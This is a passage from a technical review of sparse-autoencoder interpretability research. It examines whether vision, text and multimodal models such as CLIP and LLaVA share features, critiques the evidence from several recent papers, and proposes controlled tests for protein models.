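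Training on text also seems to affect which visual features a model learns. In *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare these encoders. They found that some features appear only in vision encoders trained with text, and they suggest that text encoders share these features. Similarly, Stevens and colleagues found a latent for Brazilian culture in CLIP but not in DINOv2.

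### Models trained on images and captions together

CLIP's training moves the vector for each photograph towards the vector for its caption. A latent that responds to dogs in both photographs and captions would therefore mainly show that the training had worked. A match between models trained separately would be much stronger evidence that networks arrive at the same features independently. Surprisingly, ordinary dictionaries for models like CLIP contain few shared latents.

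Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 4,096 latents on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which all represent images and text in one space. For each latent, they calculated

$$\text{modality score} = \frac{\text{average value on images}}{\text{average value on images} + \text{average value on text}}.$$

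A latent that responded equally to pictures and descriptions of dogs would score 0.5. Nearly all heavily used latents scored close to 0 or 1. These latents also recurred across seeds, so the split between modalities is not specific to one training run.

Many of the latents' directions were nearly at right angles to those that separate images from text, so the split between image and text latents must come partly from how the autoencoder selects latents. Suppose a latent's value before selection is 0.30 on dog photographs and 0.26 on dog captions. If it needs 0.28 to be selected, it fires only on the photographs, although its direction hardly distinguishes the two. Papadimitriou and colleagues could still link image latents to text latents by looking for pairs that have similar directions and fire on matching photographs and captions.

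A different encoder can reduce the split. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, on the same four models. It reports that a picture of a zebra and the text "a zebra in the savannah" may first activate separate latents and then converge on shared ones. But in *SynthSAEBench*, matching pursuit reconstructed its inputs well and still learned poor latents, so more sharing doesn't necessarily mean better features.

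Some of the split seems to exist in the networks themselves. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on image vectors and another on text vectors from each of four models, including CLIP. They matched latents by correlation on photographs and captions. In CLIP, an image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. Even pairs with correlations of 0.8 or more typically pointed in clearly different directions.

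The best single latent for both directions points halfway between them. If their cosine similarity is $\rho$, this latent loses a share $(1-\rho)/2$ of the concept's squared strength in each modality, or 21% for baseball. Two separate latents lose nothing, so a large enough dictionary will split the concept into one latent per modality.

The true difference in direction between image and text latents may be smaller than Lee and colleagues' measurements suggest. Two autoencoders trained on the same data often learn different directions for the same latent, so part of the measured gap between an image dictionary and a text dictionary does not come from modality. Measuring the distance between two image dictionaries trained with different seeds would show how much of the gap does.

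### Dictionaries trained to agree

Some researchers add a penalty that encourages an image and its caption to activate the same latents. Lee and colleagues analysed one that rewards joint activity with weight $\lambda$. For a single concept, the best dictionary has two latents as long as

$$\lambda < \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho},$$

and one shared latent above that. For baseball, the threshold is about 0.53. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ can therefore determine whether the dictionary contains a shared baseball latent, although the network is the same in both cases.

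Matching the latents after training avoids this problem. Lee and colleagues trained dictionaries on CLIP vectors of photographs and captions from one collection and tested them on another, COCO. The table shows how often a photograph's latents were closest to those of its own caption.

| Dictionary | Right caption first | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both modalities | 6.1% | 0.090 |
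| Shared, with the joint-activity reward | 4.7% | 0.091 |
| Shared, with a penalty on using different latents | 7.1% | 0.105 |
| Separate, not matched | 0.0% | 0.089 |
| Separate, matched after training | 16.0% | 0.089 |

The matched dictionaries did best, although nothing in their training encouraged agreement. This is good evidence that many image and text latents in CLIP correspond. But CLIP learned to align photographs with captions, so the result doesn't extend to models trained separately.

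*Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, by Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, trains a common dictionary on several vision models at once. At each step, the encoder for one randomly chosen model produces the latent values, and each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from them. This is a practical way to find and compare common concepts, but the objective rewards codes that work for every model, so a common dictionary is partly a product of the training.

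*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) enforces agreement more strictly. It adds up each latent's values across DINO and CLIP's image and text encoders, then keeps the $k$ latents with the highest totals for all three encoders. It also trains each encoder's latents to reconstruct the other encoders' activations.

Agreement between two encoders on a latent is measured by counting the labels of the 50 images on which the latent is strongest for each encoder. The similarity is the sum of the smaller count for each label divided by the sum of the larger count for each label. If one encoder's images include 40 dogs and 10 lawns and the other's include 30 dogs and 20 lawns, the similarity is (30 + 10)/(40 + 20), or 0.67.

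| Training method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Common selection and cross-reconstruction | 0.80 |
| Common selection only | 0.73 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.17 |
| Universal autoencoder | 0.22 |

Most of the agreement comes from the common selection, which would produce much of it whatever the encoders had learned. A latent can be active for DINO only on images where the method also selects it for CLIP. If the method selects a latent for 60 images, the top 50 images for any two encoders must have at least 40 in common. Training on photographs with the wrong captions might well give a high score too, because the three encoders would still select the same latents for each mismatched pair. A score of 0.80 is therefore not independent evidence that DINO and CLIP share features.

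Cross-reconstruction on new images is fairer evidence when each encoder selects its own latents. In that setting, latents from DINO, which learned from images alone, explained 46% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors and 30% in its text vectors. CLIP's latents predicted DINO's vectors worse than guessing the average would. But even DINO's own latents explained only 7% of the variance in DINO's vectors in this setting, so that failure is weak evidence about CLIP. The positive results show that the models contain related information, but not that they divide it into the same features.

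*SAVERA* (2026) also trains visual latents to correspond with latents from captions. The resulting agreement can make a system more useful, but it has the same limitation as evidence.

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) use a less direct method on Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also processes images. They group the patches of each image into regions and penalise latents that spread over several regions. Their latents match those regions better than an ordinary dictionary's, as expected when training and evaluation use the same kind of grouping. The penalty doesn't compare images with text, so agreement between modalities is a fairer test than agreement with the regions.

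Liao and colleagues had language models describe the image patches and the words that activate each latent, then judge whether the two descriptions were consistent. The last two columns below, calculated by multiplying the paper's figures, give the share of all describable latents that respond consistently to both modalities.

| Layer | Consistent among two-modality latents, ordinary | The same, structured | Consistent among all latents, ordinary | The same, structured |
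|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4% | 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 32.2% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 30.8% | 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

Liao and colleagues emphasise the improvement in the first pair of columns, but the overall share of consistent latents fell in three of the four layers because the structured dictionary had fewer latents that responded to both modalities.

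A latent can respond to both modalities without representing the same concept in both, as their dog latents show. One fires on pictures of dogs and on words like "puppy", so it represents the same concept in both. The other two represent different concepts in each modality. One fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire", and the other fires on descriptions of Pomeranians and on pictures of city skylines.

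### Using a language model's dictionary on images

LLaVA models convert image patches into tokens for an existing language model, so researchers can take a dictionary trained on that language model's activations on text and apply it to images without retraining. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues did this in a work-in-progress report, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B and a version of LLaVA built on that model.

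At the input, the most common latents for dolphin pictures made no sense, including one for cooking recipes and server deployment. By layer 10, a latent for underwater animals fired on 88 of 100 dolphin pictures. On pictures of clouds, a layer-12 latent for cloud computing fired on 89 of 100. This suggests that the image representations had moved towards the word "cloud", including its unrelated meanings, and not just the concept of clouds in the sky.

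Chen and colleagues also report that a classifier using these latents recognised 100 kinds of object almost as well as LLaVA's own image encoder. This shows that the latents preserve visual information, but a random dictionary might preserve much of it too. The examples are therefore stronger evidence than the classifier's performance that latents keep their meaning.

A latent may fire on relevant pictures but have little to do with how the model uses them. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied a larger model, LLaVA-NeXT. They calculated the average difference between the activations for two classes of images and added it to the image tokens of a new picture. When they added the direction for "pizza", the model described a farm with hay bales as a picnic scene. But directions calculated from the names of the classes worked no better than random vectors. The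 model evidently used directions for objects in images that differed from those for the corresponding words.

Rajaram and colleagues also trained dictionaries on image and text tokens together. The two modalities mostly had separate representations, with more sharing in deeper layers. However, deleting all the image tokens after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, probably because the model had already moved the visual information into the text tokens. Some of the sharing in deeper layers may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

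Some older evidence suggests that images and text share features for dogs in deep layers. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) learned 20 concepts from image tokens for which a multimodal model predicted the word "dog". Six resembled concepts learned from text tokens. The comparison was by eye, and the image tokens had already passed through most of the language model.

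### Using a dictionary on other kinds of text

Reusing a dictionary can fail even within one network. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained a dictionary on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for general web text and tested it on other kinds of text. For each kind, they then trained 1,024 extra latents to reconstruct what the first dictionary had missed.

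| Text | Explained variance | With extra latents |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 0.719 | – |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |

The extra latents made up for the losses while adding only about five active latents per token. The network had therefore represented chemistry and Russian in a form an autoencoder could capture, but the original dictionary lacked the latents for them. The loss also depends on the dictionary. A public one for Llama 3.1 8B explained almost as much of the variance on Russian (0.657) as on general text (0.672). If a dictionary can miss chemistry and Russian features in the network it was trained on, its failure on another network is little evidence that the two networks have different features.

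### Models with no inputs in common

None of these matching studies includes a protein, tabular or game-playing model, so they provide no direct evidence on whether such models share features with language or vision models. The recurrence of dead latents or feature splitting isn't direct evidence either.

Without paired inputs, researchers can't calculate the correlation between latents from different models or the overlap between their neighbourhoods. They could still compare the patterns of similarity within each dictionary. For instance, a protein model might arrange enzyme families in a tree, much as a language model arranges animals. If the branches matched, that would show that both models use hierarchies, but not that the latent for an enzyme family means the same as the latent for dogs. The match could also come from the autoencoder, since sparse dictionaries tend to divide hierarchies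 and curves in similar ways.

Researchers could pair protein sequences with their written database entries, chess positions with commentary, and robots' camera images with written instructions. A test could match a protein model's latents to a language model's using half of the proteins and their descriptions, then check whether the matches hold for unrelated protein families in the other half. It would also need shuffled descriptions and an untrained protein model as controls. If a latent for zinc-binding sites matched the language model's latent for zinc binding under these conditions, the two models would share a concept in a meaningful sense. But the test could not match latents for patterns that nobody has described in words.
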